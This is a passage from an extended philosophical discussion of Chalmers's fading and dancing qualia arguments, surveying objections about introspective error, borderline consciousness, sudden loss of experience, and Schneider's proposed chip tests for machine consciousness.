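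We usually extend regularities to new materials. For example, we assume that gravity applies to a newly invented plastic. But the question here is whether experience depends on the material, so extending the regularity to silicon assumes much of what Chalmers wants to show.

### Trusting Joe and distrusting Robot

Schwitzgebel (2024) argues in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* that the argument is meant for people who think Robot, the all-silicon isomorph, may describe vivid experiences without experiencing anything. Anyone who already believes Robot's descriptions doesn't need the argument. But Joe says exactly the same things as Robot, through the same kind of process, so Schwitzgebel sees no reason why this audience should trust Joe and distrust Robot.

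Schwitzgebel then compares two systems from the middle of the series that differ by only a few chips. If Robot is not conscious, then one of them, system J, is not conscious either, while the other, system I, might still have some faint experience. The audience would then have to distrust J's report of vivid red, so it would be odd to have much confidence in the same report from system I. We could extend our trust in ordinary people along the series towards Robot, or extend our distrust of Robot back towards ordinary people, and Schwitzgebel thinks nothing in the case determines where we should stop.

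Proving that introspection is infallible would not help Chalmers, because a sceptic could then say that Robot does not introspect at all and only produces sentences that sound like introspection. We would then have to ask whether Joe introspects, and we could not answer by pointing to Joe's organisation, because Robot has the same one.

Chalmers can reply that Joe is conscious and Robot is not. His premise concerns conscious beings, so a person can consistently distrust everything Robot says and still find it incredible that a conscious, thoughtful man is wrong about his own headache. This answers the charge of inconsistency but does not explain why having a little experience should make someone's reports accurate. If J can say "vivid red" with no experience at all, the process that produces those words does not need experience. I's words come from nearly the same process, and it would be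 a strange coincidence if they became reliable as soon as a faint experience was present.

Schwitzgebel also explains how Joe could be mistaken about his experience, using a deliberately crude model of introspection. Suppose a module in the brain uses a signal from the visual areas to judge whether an experience of red is going on. If surgeons replace the visual areas with perfect substitutes, the module receives the same signal as before, whether or not there is any experience of red. He compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns its light green. A person with excellent eyesight will call the tree green, and nobody would conclude that their eyesight was bad.

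Real introspection is surely messier, but the explanation doesn't depend on a module. It requires only that people's judgements about their experience result from signals in the brain, and that substitutes can copy those signals. Chalmers accepts both. Someone who takes Robot seriously should therefore expect Joe to be mistaken, so the fading argument gives them little further reason to drop their doubts about whether silicon can support consciousness. Schwitzgebel grants that it would be more elegant if Joe and Robot were both conscious and both right, but his sceptic suspects that nature is not elegant on this point.

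### Whether anything is wrong with Joe

Block (2023), in *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, disputes Chalmers's claim that Joe is rational and suffers from "no functional pathology". One normal function of an experience of pink is to make people judge that they are seeing pink. Joe's experience of pink makes him judge that he is seeing bright red, and he would deny seeing pink if asked. His introspection has failed, and Block thinks such a failure counts as a functional pathology.

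In another sense, Joe has no pathology, because each of his parts affects the others as it should. Block says that the only apparent reason to prefer this sense is functionalism, which the argument is supposed to support. Chalmers could drop the phrase and list the conditions that make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception, but then he would need a reason to leave Joe's condition off the list.

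Mogensen agrees with the objection but would not be surprised if somebody repaired the argument, because something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe's case. One possible repair is to judge Joe's rationality by signs he would show whether or not functionalism is true. Chalmers himself mentions some of these signs: Joe's beliefs fit together, he draws sensible inferences, and he doesn't invent excuses when questioned.

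This repair removes the circularity but leaves the premise with little support. Block thinks that rationality consists mostly of reasoning, evaluating and deciding, and that someone could do all three perfectly even if their thinking were cut off from their experience. He argues throughout the book that perceiving and thinking are different in kind, so he has independent grounds for expecting them to be separable. To exclude Joe, Chalmers has to show that anyone who reasons soundly also introspects accurately, and the list of signs does not show this.

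Block uses a theory he does not believe to show what a critic can say about ordinary people. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose have proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes that help cells keep their shape. On this theory, the microtubules in our neurons cause our reports of experience, and the reports are accurate. Joe has lost many of his microtubules, so something else causes his reports, and they are inaccurate. His case therefore doesn't count against the theory's account of us. Block would say the same about his own candidate, the electrochemical character of neurons.

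He draws a comparison with a text message he might send himself, saying "Just ran out of milk". The message is good evidence that he used to have milk. It would be misleading if the world had come into existence a second ago with the message already on his phone. That is absurd but possible, and the possibility doesn't make ordinary messages worthless as evidence.

The comparison is awkward for Block, because anyone who thinks Joe is possible needs a reason to believe they are not in Joe's position. Vacchablogga considers the obvious reasons. Natural selection doesn't provide one, because a creature that is right about its experience has no more offspring than a functionally identical creature that is wrong. Simplicity doesn't either, because the idea that we happen to be made of the wrong material for accurate introspection is not especially complicated, unlike the idea that the world began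 a second ago.

Vacchablogga concludes that we may have to accept the premise to study consciousness at all, since any theory has to start from what people know about their experience. But this is a practical reason, and it does not justify relying on the premise in other decisions. If chemists could develop a drug only by assuming, without evidence, some fact about how it acts in the body, their need to assume it would not give a patient a reason to take the drug. Similarly, researchers' need to accept the premise would not give anyone a reason to let surgeons replace their brain.

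If experience is a kind of neural activity, Block has a better answer to the sceptical question, because the experience itself causes people's judgements about it, just as a tree causes someone looking at it to judge that it is there. We ordinarily count the judgement about the tree as knowledge, even though a sophisticated enough device could have produced the same judgement without the tree. Chalmers cannot dismiss this answer for leaving introspection open to doubt, because he concedes that Joe is logically possible and so faces a version of the same doubt.

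Michael Tye has also defended the fading argument, but he relies on how implausible Joe seems, whereas Chalmers appeals to what we have observed. Block counts ten uses of "plausible" or related words at the crucial points in Tye's argument. The problem with relying on plausibility alone, as the philosopher Adam Pautz pointed out, is that people don't normally discover contingent facts by finding the alternatives implausible. If Joe could exist under other laws of nature, then it is a contingent fact that he cannot exist under ours.

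### Mistakes that people really make

Some people are wrong about whether they can see. In Anton syndrome, damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain, usually from a stroke, leaves a person blind, but the person denies being blind. Patients walk into furniture, describe things that are not there, and blame the lighting. The syndrome is very rare, and one count found only 28 published cases between 1965 and 2016.

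Chalmers excludes patients with Anton syndrome, who are blind but believe they can see, because their reasoning is impaired, and says that in such people "anything goes". Mogensen thinks Chalmers still has to explain why it is so much harder to believe that Joe could lose his visual experience without noticing than to believe in Anton syndrome, which exists. The mistakes are comparable in size, but the patients have lost the function of sight as well as the experience, so they fail when asked to count fingers, whereas Joe counts them correctly. It is also unclear what the patients are wrong about, since some may be mistaking vivid mental images for sight, in which case they are right to say that they are having visual experiences.

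Block prefers the example of people who deny that one side of their body is paralysed. In 2008 Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues tested eight patients with a paralysed left arm, four of whom denied the paralysis. They put a rubber hand where the patient's own hand would be. When the four who denied their paralysis tried to move the hand, they tended to say it had moved, although they could see it lying still. The other four were much less likely to say so.

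Block suggests that such patients may experience the arm as motionless while claiming that it moves. That would be the kind of split between experience and judgement that Chalmers finds incredible. But Block admits that in the videos he has watched, nobody asks the patients what they experience, only whether the arm is moving. The patients are also not rational about their condition, since they try to walk and fall over.

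Glaucoma is a closer match in one respect, because it doesn't impair people's reasoning. The disease slowly destroys parts of the visual field. David Crabb and colleagues reported in 2013 that 13 of 50 patients with measurable loss had been completely unaware of it. When the researchers showed the patients pictures of how a scene might look to them, none chose the one with a black tunnel around the edge. So people can fail to notice a gradual loss even when they reason normally. Unlike Joe, though, the patient can learn of the loss from an eye test, which records that they didn't press the button when a light flashed in the missing area.

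The man with the switch has more in common with people who fail to see a change in front of them, which psychologists call change blindness. In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin had a researcher stop people on a university campus to ask for directions. Two men carrying a door walked between them, and a different person took the researcher's place behind the door. Only 7 of the 15 people noticed that they were talking to someone else.

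Ronald Rensink and colleagues showed people two versions of a photograph in alternation, each for about a quarter of a second, with a brief blank between them. People needed an average of 17 alternations to spot a change to a less interesting part of the scene. Without the blank, they needed one or two, because the flicker of the change drew their attention.

People usually miss a change when they are not attending to the thing that changes, so these failures fall outside Chalmers's premise. The pedestrians were presumably attending to the person they were talking to, but perhaps not to his face. Once somebody points out the difference between two photographs, everyone can see it, but the man with the switch would never find the difference in the apple, however long he looked and even if he knew exactly what change to expect.

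A study of colour comes closer to Joe's situation. Michael Cohen and colleagues (2020) had people look around realistic scenes in a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes, and gradually removed the colour from everything except the area they were looking at. In the most extreme condition, with less than 5 per cent of the display in colour, almost a third of the people noticed nothing. They may have been wrong to think they were experiencing a fully coloured scene, or their brains may have filled in the missing colour so that they did experience one. The study can't settle which, because people would report a colourful scene in either case.

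People's more general descriptions of their experience are also less reliable than one would expect. In 1942 about 71 per cent of 277 American students told the psychologist Warren Middleton that they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. When Schwitzgebel gave the same questionnaire to 124 students in 2001, about 18 per cent said so. Dreams are unlikely to have changed that much, so one group was probably mistaken. But both groups were describing dreams from memory, whereas Chalmers's premise concerns experience that a person is having and attending to now.

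None of these people is in Joe's position. Researchers discover that a person is mistaken about their experience when the person's words do not fit something else they do, such as walking into a table or missing a flash of light. Joe's words fit everything else he does, because his functioning is normal by hypothesis. If people like Joe existed, no study would reveal them, so the failure to find one is not evidence that they are impossible. The real cases do show that honest and intelligent people can be wrong about their experience on a large scale, which makes Joe somewhat less bizarre than he first appears.

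### A change of experience and an experience of change

It is harder to explain how the man could fail to notice the switch, because the colour is supposed to change while he is staring at it. In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) reply that Chalmers has not shown that anyone experiences a change.

Van Heuveln and his co-authors call the subject Bob and suppose that surgeons copy his visual cortex in silicon. CarboBob is Bob's body and brain with the original visual cortex connected. SiliBob is the same body and brain with the silicon cortex connected instead. CarboBob sees an apple as red and SiliBob sees it as blue. Flipping a switch between the two cortices replaces CarboBob with SiliBob, so the experience changes, but this does not mean that either system experiences a change. They accuse Chalmers of treating these as the same thing. Similarly, when one newsreader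 takes over from another, the voice on the radio changes, but neither newsreader finds that their own voice has changed.

They agree with Chalmers that it would be very implausible for Bob to experience dancing colours and report nothing. They deny that he would experience them, and give three arguments:

1. To experience a change, Bob has to remember what he saw before. People remember a colour by using some of the same mechanisms they use to see it, and in Bob those mechanisms are in the cortex that the switch controls. So SiliBob sees the apple as blue and also remembers it as blue.
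2. Suppose that each flip destroys Bob's whole brain and instantly creates a copy in the other material. The silicon brain would have the same experiences even if there had never been a carbon one, so it cannot be aware of taking over from a carbon brain.
3. SiliBob's experiences depend on his physical state. Just after the switch, that state is the same as if he had been made partly of silicon all along. In that case he would have noticed no change, so he notices none now.

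The accusation that Chalmers equivocates between a change of experience and an experience of change is not quite fair. He agrees that the man notices nothing. His premise, that a rational, attentive person can notice a significant change in their experience, relates the two without confusing them. He does need the man to be the same person before and after the switch, because nobody expects one person to notice that another sees a different colour.

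This is why he lets the switch control no more than about a tenth of the brain. The example in which the whole brain is destroyed and copied goes beyond that limit, so it may well involve two people. Van Heuveln and colleagues prefer not to count people, since the answer depends on whether one chooses to define sameness by material or by organisation. But hardly anyone uses a definition so strict that a small implant creates a new person, just as somebody who loses a tenth of their brain to a stroke is still the same person.

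The argument from memory is the stronger objection, because it works even if there is only one Bob. Chalmers relies on how striking the change would be. But if Bob's memory of the last few seconds changes along with what he sees, he never has both red and blue to compare. After one flip of the switch, it would seem to him exactly as if he had been looking at a blue apple all along. It is no longer obvious that a rational person should be able to detect the change.

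However, this explanation works only if the switch controls everything that determines the colour Bob remembers. If part of that lies in tissue the surgeons left alone, he could see blue, remember red and judge that they match, which is about as strange as Chalmers says.

Block offers a similar explanation in his reply to Tye. Tye had argued that if experience disappeared during replacement, the patient would have to acquire a new concept of pain, in a way unlike any other case of learning a concept. Block thinks that a concept of an experience includes a sample of it, perhaps a memory or an image. As the chips went in, the sample would change along with the experience, and the patient would keep using the same word. Schwitzgebel compares such a change to a shade of maroon looking slightly different after a blink, which people can miss because they have no concept or memory precise enough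 to record it. He admits that red and green are much further apart, but thinks the man with the switch would also lack a concept or memory suited to recording the difference.

In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides suggests that someone switched back and forth between two circuits with the same organisation might notice something. If the brain is not fully deterministic, the circuits could receive the same signals and still drift into different states. Switching repeatedly would then produce a pattern of signals that neither circuit would have produced alone. Aides compares this to a film that alternates frames from two slightly different versions of the same scene, and so flickers even though each version looks normal by itself.

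Chalmers could avoid this flicker by having the backup copy the original's random events as they happen. Switching between two living circuits would cause the same flicker, so if the man noticed it, he would learn that his brain is noisy, but nothing about whether silicon changes the colours he experiences.

### Asking the patient

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposes a practical test of whether chips can support experience, which is to replace part of a person's brain with them. She imagines a patient in 2045 who goes to a company called I,Brain to have an ageing brain upgraded. The patient stays awake while surgeons replace a region responsible for some aspect of consciousness, and says whether anything has gone missing, such as part of the visual field. If something has, the chip may be made of the wrong material, and if years of improvements never solve the problem, we should perhaps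 conclude that the material is unsuitable. If nothing goes missing, the material can support experience, at least inside a brain, but a machine built from the same chips might still lack the right organisation.

*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes a version of Schneider's chip test in which the tester temporarily suppresses activity in a region of their own brain, relies on a chip instead, and introspects. Passing is supposed to show that the chip supports experience, but failing proves little because the cause might be a faulty connection.

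They object that the test has an "audience problem", much like the one Schwitzgebel finds in the fading argument. The test is meant for people who worry that a chip could convincingly perform a neuron's function without supporting experience. But those people should also worry that such a chip would lead the tester to report sincerely that everything was fine, and people without the original worry do not need the test.

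If the chip is a perfect functional substitute, we can prove that the tester will report no change. Let R(t) be the state of everything outside the replaced region at time t, including the tester's memory and mouth, and let s(t) be the signals the region sends out. Then

R(t+1) = F(R(t), input(t), s(t)),

where F stands for the way the rest of the brain and body works, which the surgeons have not altered. At the start, R is the same as it would have been without the operation. As long as R stays the same, the chip receives the signals that the neurons would have received, so it sends out the signals they would have sent, and R is the same at the next step too. This holds at every step, including the one at which the tester answers. In a brain with some randomness, the chances of each answer stay the same.

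The proof makes no assumptions about experience, so it applies whether or not the chip supports any. Hearing "no change" should therefore not alter anyone's opinion, as with the man at the switch. Schneider's test is supposed to be better because the tester has direct access to their own experience. Vacchablogga accepts that the patient might have evidence during the operation that nobody else has, but the patient could not remember it afterwards, or even form the belief that anything had changed.

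Schneider does not expect real chips to be perfect substitutes. They might be faster than the tissue they replaced, or only rough copies of it. She calls a chip that gives a false impression of experience a "sham qualia chip", and argues that building one would take so much deliberate effort that we would know it was a sham. Schwitzgebel replied that he was not sure a sham would be any harder to build than the real thing. Engineers who try to copy the signals a region sends out will also copy the ones that lead people to say they are conscious, without intending to fool anybody.

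Her argument has more force when the engineers have copied only some of the signals. Suppose they design a chip to sort colours and ignore whatever makes people say that colours look vivid. If the patient still reports that everything looks as vivid as before, this is a little surprising, and one explanation is that the chip supports experience just as the neurons did. Someone might put the chance of such a report at 80 per cent if the chip supports experience and 10 per cent if it does not. If they began 50 per cent confident that the chip supports experience, the report should raise their confidence to about 89 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is the weak point, because if the signals for sorting colours are the same ones that lead people to call them vivid, a chip without experience would produce the report just as easily.

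If a patient with an imperfect chip reports that their sight is fading, the report is also ambiguous. By the proof above, they can report this only if the chip has sent out different signals from those the neurons would have sent, so the report shows that the chip failed to reproduce the neurons' function. It doesn't show that a chip that fully reproduced that function would fail to support experience. But if a patient sorted colours perfectly and insisted that they were guessing, we would learn that sorting colours and seeming to see them depend on different signals. And if engineers matched every signal they knew of and patients still reported a loss, the engineers must have missed a signal, perhaps a chemical one that spreads between cells without passing through a synapse.

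## Whether experience must fade or stop at one step

Joe's mistakes about his own experience matter only if gradually replacing neurons with silicon must at some point produce someone like him. Chalmers thinks it must, unless experience vanishes at a single step, which would require a break in the laws of nature. Mogensen answers that partway through the replacement there may be no fact about whether the subject is conscious. He also argues that losing a vivid experience at a single step is less strange than it sounds.

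### Neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious

Mogensen argues on behalf of someone who accepts the identity theory, on which an experience is a kind of brain activity. He suggests that the original person's experience of the basketball game is a pattern of activity linking neurons all over the brain, and that an experience of a different character would be a different pattern. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, because each chip sends the signals that the neuron it replaced would have sent. The pattern is clearly still brain activity when the brain contains a few chips, and clearly isn't when everything is silicon, but the meaning of "brain" doesn't settle how many chips are too many.

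So the subject definitely has E at the start of the series and definitely lacks it at the end. In between, it is indeterminate whether the subject has E. At every point, the subject definitely has no experience other than E, because no other pattern ever occurs. Joe never sees a washed-out pink. In the middle cases, it is indeterminate whether he sees the original bright red, and he sees nothing else.

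Mogensen compares this to replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without changing the statue's shape. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else.

Many theories of vagueness hold that a sentence about a borderline case is neither true nor false, which philosophers call a truth-value gap. One such theory, supervaluationism, defines truth using sharpenings, which are the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. A sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. We can also give a sentence a degree of truth, which is higher when more sharpenings make it true.

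Suppose the term "brain activity" could be made precise in only five ways, requiring at least 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 per cent of the active parts to be living neurons.

| Living share of the active parts | Sharpenings on which the pattern is brain activity | "The subject has E" | "The subject has some other experience" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 5 | True | False |
| 55% | 3 of 5 | Neither, degree 0.6 | False |
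| 35% | 1 of 5 | Neither, degree 0.2 | False |
| 10% | 0 of 5 | False | False |

One replacement brings the living share from exactly 50 per cent to just under it. "The subject has E before this step and lacks it afterwards" is true on only one sharpening, so it is not true. Nor is it true of any other step. In this sense experience never vanishes suddenly. It doesn't fade in Chalmers's sense either, since nobody in the series has a dimmer experience than the original person. Only the degree to which it is true that the subject has E declines.

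Joe still says that he sees bright red. On each sharpening, he either sees it and is right, or experiences nothing, like Robot. Chalmers's premise about introspection covers only conscious subjects, so Joe is no longer a counterexample to it. Mogensen adds that Chalmers generalises the premise from observed cases, none of which is an uncontroversial case of indeterminate consciousness.

This is a better reply than insisting that Joe could be wrong about his own headache, because it lets the identity theorist accept everything Chalmers says about introspection. However, it requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which Chalmers and many others deny.

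### Whether consciousness has borderline cases

People who deny that there are borderline cases of consciousness often compare it to a light. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, says that a light may be bright or dim, but it is on if it gives off any light at all. Similarly, an experience can be faint or confused and still be an experience.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, argues by elimination that there are borderline cases of consciousness. Either nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious systems, or some systems fall in between. He finds the first two options highly counterintuitive. A sharp line fits poorly with most scientific theories, which tie consciousness to something that comes in degrees, such as how widely information is available in the brain.

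A defender of the sharp line might say that consciousness appears suddenly, as ice does when water reaches freezing point. Schwitzgebel points out that even water passes through intermediate states on close inspection. Many other properties of water change as it freezes, whereas falling asleep and going under anaesthesia don't always involve a sudden change in many brain functions at once. If consciousness switched on while almost nothing else changed, it would have little effect on what people think or do.

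Alternatively, the line might separate having no consciousness from having the smallest possible amount, just as owning one penny differs from owning nothing. But it is hard to think of a creature with so little consciousness. A lizard has complex eyesight, so if it has visual experience at all, it presumably experiences more than a grey dot. Looking for something simple enough leads towards the view that nearly everything is conscious. Schwitzgebel notes that similar reasoning led Chalmers to consider systems as simple as a thermostat.

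The main arguments on the other side concern what people can conceive. Michael Antony, who also devised the case of Sam's pain, argues that to understand a vague concept, we must be able to imagine a series of cases running from clear non-examples through borderline cases to clear examples. We can do this for "bald" by varying the amount of hair. Antony thinks there is nothing we could vary in this way for "conscious". Varying the amount of experience wouldn't work, because any experience at all makes a state conscious, nor would varying brain activity, because the ordinary concept of consciousness doesn't specify a physical basis.

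Simon thinks this argument is open to serious objections and offers another. He holds that for every borderline case there is a description that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, "five feet ten" shows why a man is a borderline case of "tall" in a room of ordinary European men. Zombies are imaginary beings that are physically just like people but have no experience. If they are conceivable, we could know everything about Joe's neurons and chips and still coherently suppose that he has no experience, so no physical description can show that someone is a borderline case of consciousness. Simon argues that descriptions in terms of experience can't show this either.

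An identity theorist will want to compare consciousness with water. Simon accepts that if "water" names a chemical kind, a mixture of three parts water and one part lookalike liquid may be a borderline case of water. The identity theorist can then argue that a brain of three parts neurons and one part silicon may likewise be a borderline case of consciousness. Simon replies that the rules for using "water" connect the word to a chemical kind, while the rules for using "conscious" don't connect it to anything physical.

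Schwitzgebel replies that such arguments reveal at most the limits of our concept of consciousness. In 1500, people might have thought that being alive was all or nothing and that being gold was a matter of degree, and they would have been wrong about both. He also thinks it is incoherent to ask what a borderline state would be like, because there is nothing determinate that it is like. Asking this is like refusing to believe in a borderline shade of green until someone matches it to a sample of definite green.

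This seems a good answer for the identity theorist, who never expected the ordinary concept of consciousness to reveal what consciousness is made of. Mogensen makes the related point that "brain activity" is obviously vague, so anyone who assumes that consciousness is sharp comes close to assuming that it is not brain activity.

In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), Michael Tye argues that consciousness must be vague if it is physical, but that it can't be vague, because nobody can conceive of a borderline case. He proposes that the smallest particles of matter already have a basic quality, which he calls consciousness\*, and that a large system acquires this quality from its particles when they form representations that are "poised" to guide action and thought. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that being poised is itself vague, as Tye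 admits, so a sharp cut-off would be just as arbitrary on his theory as on the ones he rejects. The reviewer also suggests that borderline cases are hard to imagine because imagining an experience from the inside means putting oneself in a similar state. An accurate attempt to imagine a borderline experience would therefore be only borderline conscious itself.

Even if Tye is right, his theory doesn't support the view that neurons are special. Silicon atoms would have consciousness* too, and Robot's representations would guide its actions just as the original person's did, so Robot would presumably be conscious.

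### A sentence in ever fainter pencil

Epistemicists reject truth-value gaps. They think every vague word has a sharp boundary, but nobody can know where it is. On their view, a single neuron makes the difference between a brain and something that is not quite a brain. If Mogensen's identity theorist is also right about experience, replacing that neuron would end a vivid experience all at once.

Supervaluationists face a milder version of this problem. Each of the five sharpenings in the example puts the loss of E at some step, so "there is a step at which the subject loses E" is true on all of them, even though they don't all put the loss at the same step. Mogensen therefore also uses an analogy to defend sudden loss directly.

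If you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in pencil over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing grows fainter until there is nothing on the page. But as long as the sentence can be read, it still describes the socks as bright yellow. The fading affects the pencil marks, which are the vehicle of the sentence, but not its content.

Experiences also have content, because they present the world as being a certain way. Mogensen suggests that each new chip might degrade the vehicle that carries this content, which on the identity theory is brain activity, while the game continues to look as bright as ever. Eventually one more replacement would leave no vehicle, and the content would disappear all at once.

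Joe doesn't notice that the vehicle of his experience is badly degraded. To explain why, Mogensen uses an observation that goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore, that people who try to attend to their experience of a blue sky end up attending to the blue of the sky. Mogensen assumes only that it is rare or difficult to become aware of an experience apart from what it presents. Joe's experience presents the same bright red as the original person's, so he is right about its content and, unsurprisingly, misses the change in its vehicle.

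The analogy is a good reply to the complaint that the cut-off would be arbitrary and mysterious. We can explain how a slight change in pressure can make the difference between a sentence and a blank page without a special law of nature. If an experience just is brain activity, there is also no separate law linking the two that would have to contain a jump.

The analogy fits less well at the end of the series, where the page is blank but Robot's chips still carry every signal the neurons carried. A closer analogy would be tracing the pencilled sentence in ink, one stroke at a time, while rubbing out the pencil. The page would then still describe Teru's socks. Mogensen allows that an unconscious vehicle with similar content might form while the conscious one disappears, so he could say that an inked sentence has replaced the pencilled one. But the analogy gives no reason to think that only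 the pencilled sentence corresponds to a conscious vehicle. It shows that sudden loss makes sense if experience needs neurons, but the identity theorist still has to argue that experience needs them.

### An equation with a cliff

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, defend sudden loss with mathematics. They argue that what matters about a changing system is often the state in which it settles, and that this can change abruptly when something underneath it changes only slightly. As Mogensen describes their example, H measures how vivid an experience is and L corresponds to the number of active neurons. L can be negative, so it has to be a rescaled count. Vividness changes over time according to the equation

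dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

H settles where the right-hand side is zero. One solution is H = 0, which means no experience. For the others, we can divide by H to get L + H² − H⁴ = 0, which gives

H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2.

When L is between −1/4 and 0, there are two positive solutions. The larger is stable, so H returns to it after a small disturbance. The smaller is a tipping point. H rises to the vivid state if it starts above this point and falls to zero if it starts below it.

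| L | Vivid state | Tipping point | Is H = 0 stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | None | No |
| −0.16 | 0.89 | 0.45 | Yes |
| −0.24 | 0.77 | 0.63 | Yes |
| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Yes |
| −0.26 | None | None | Yes |

As L falls, the two positive solutions move closer together until they meet at L = −1/4, where H² is 1/2 and H is about 0.71. Below that, 1 + 4L is negative and has no real square root, so H = 0 is the only solution left. Vividness therefore falls from 1 to about 0.71 as L falls from 0 to −1/4, and then one more replacement reduces it to zero.

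Mogensen objects that H still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero. The stability of the vivid state changes abruptly, but he doesn't think stability is a magnitude, so the example doesn't contradict Chalmers's claim that one magnitude always depends continuously on another. He adds that the equation doesn't determine whether H falls quickly or slowly, and that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness follows such an equation.

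His first objection is right, and the equation shows that it is serious. If L is a small distance d below −1/4, H takes about π/√d units of time to pass the region near 0.71. That is about 314 units when d is 0.0001, and about 3,142 when d is 0.000001. Replacing one neuron out of billions would change L very little, so the loss would be slow compared with the system's normal timescale. Throughout the fall, the subject's experience would grow fainter while the subject insisted that it was vivid, as in Joe's case. Even the earlier decline from 1 to 0.71 involves some unnoticed fading.

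The model also implies that putting the last neuron back would not restore the experience. L would rise to −1/4 or just above it, but H would stay at zero, because zero is stable there too. The surgeons would have to raise L to at least 0 before a slight disturbance could bring the experience back. So two people could have the same number of living neurons, organised in the same way, and one could have a vivid experience while the other had none, because of what had happened to them earlier. Anyone who thinks that experience is just present brain activity would find that hard to accept.

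### Less experience of the same kind

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, proposes that Joe's experience could decrease in quantity while its quality stayed the same. He argues that two brains in exactly the same painful state have two pains rather than one. Otherwise, torturing somebody would add no pain to the world if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere, and in an infinite universe one almost certainly would. So the quantity of a pain can vary without any change in how it feels to those who have it.

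To show that the quantity need not be a whole number, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, then imagines building it from unreliable parts. In one example, a part gives the correct output 99 per cent of the time. If A, B and C in the three-component system were this reliable, they would get through 100 steps without an error about once in 20 runs, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05.

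Suppose a computer whose parts may be unreliable happens to go through every step of a conscious program correctly. If its parts are almost perfectly reliable, it is surely running the program. If their outputs are completely random, it isn't running anything, and the correct sequence is a coincidence. Between these extremes, reliability varies smoothly and affects every part of the experience equally. Bostrom concludes that the quantity of experience also varies smoothly, so a system might have 0.85 of an experience. On his view, a pain of quantity 0.3 hurts just as much as a pain of quantity 1. There is less of it only in the sense that there is less pain when one person is in pain than when two people are.

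If this happened to Joe, he would see bright red and correctly say so. The quality of his experience would not change, so he would notice no change in it.

Mogensen objects that if the quality of the experience survives every reduction in quantity, then Robot, at the end of the series, is conscious. If it survives only until the last step, then the experience disappears suddenly, and Bostrom doesn't dispute Chalmers's rejection of sudden loss. This objection is weaker than it looks. When a puddle of red paint dries up without turning pink, its last drop is as red as the rest, but the amount of paint shrinks gradually. Chalmers's complaint about sudden loss was that replacing one neuron would have an enormous effect, and going from a billionth of an experience to none is a very small change.

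More seriously, the argument for fractional experiences doesn't apply to the chips. The computer had less experience because its parts were unreliable, but silicon chips could be just as reliable as neurons. If the right program is enough for consciousness, as Bostrom assumes, Robot would have a whole experience. Someone who thinks neurons matter would need a separate reason to believe that the quantity of experience depends on the quantity of living tissue. Bostrom claims only to have undermined one argument for Chalmers's principle, and says the principle may be plausible on other grounds.

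He also considers calling the intermediate cases indeterminate and using fractions to describe them more precisely. That would bring the two proposals closer together, but Mogensen distinguishes them in his 2024 working paper. "Someone is in pain" is presumably no truer when two people are in pain than when one is.

### Replacing the visual neurons first

All these proposals treat Joe's experience as something he keeps or loses as a whole. This is natural if the surgeons replace neurons at random, but Mogensen considers what happens if they first replace all the neurons that encode visual information and no others.

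The neurons for hearing and pain are then still alive and working. If experience is brain activity, we would expect Joe to hear the crowd and feel his headache but see nothing. He would be definitely conscious and definitely wrong to think he sees bright red uniforms, so Chalmers's argument would work again. The other proposals have the same problem. The quantity of Joe's visual experience could fall to zero while he kept all of his headache, and an equation that only counts neurons doesn't distinguish the ones used for seeing from the rest.

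Mogensen avoids this result by assuming what he calls neural holism. The activity that encodes sounds, for example, produces an experience of sound only as part of an overall pattern of brain activity that combines information from all the senses. After the surgeons replace the visual neurons, this pattern still includes visual information, but part of it runs through silicon. If the pattern still counts as brain activity, Joe has the whole original experience, including the sight of the game. If it doesn't count, he has no experience at all. If it is a borderline case, it is indeterminate whether he has any experience. So there is no case in which he definitely hears the game without seeing it.

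People blinded by damage to the visual cortex clearly have other experiences. Mogensen says their case is different because their overall pattern lacks visual information but still runs entirely through living tissue.

In the working paper, Mogensen understandably calls his reliance on holism the "greatest weakness" of his response. If replacing Joe's visual neurons with chips is enough to make the overall pattern a borderline case of brain activity, then it is indeterminate whether he has a headache, even though the neurons involved in pain are untouched. If the surgeons now unplug the chips, Joe goes blind, but the remaining pattern involves only living neurons, so he definitely has a headache again. It is hard to believe that chips in the visual areas could affect a headache in this way when they send exactly the signals that the neurons sent.

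Mogensen supports the assumption by deriving it from phenomenal holism, the view that a person's sights, sounds and pains at any moment are conscious only because they belong to one total experience. If total experiences are overall patterns of brain activity, and particular experiences are parts of those patterns, neural holism follows. Phenomenal holism would explain why everything a person experiences at one time seems to belong together, and it fits well with global workspace theory. Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism with some reservations, but he doesn't accept that experiences are brain activity.

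Others reject holism because they think seeing can depend on activity at the back of the brain alone, as recurrent processing theory suggests. Block accepts a theory of this kind, so he can't easily use Mogensen's answer. He instead denies that Joe would have to be right about his own experience. Mogensen argues that such theories are a problem for Chalmers too, because if activity at the back of the brain is enough for a visual experience, people may have experiences they can't report, and so may not know their own experience as well as Chalmers assumes.

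On a local theory, the patient G.K. might experience a face that he says he can't see. Joe would make the opposite mistake. With his visual neurons replaced, he would say that he sees a bright, detailed basketball game while having no visual experience at all. Someone could accept that people sometimes experience more than they can report and still find it incredible that a rational person could be so wrong about whether they are seeing anything.

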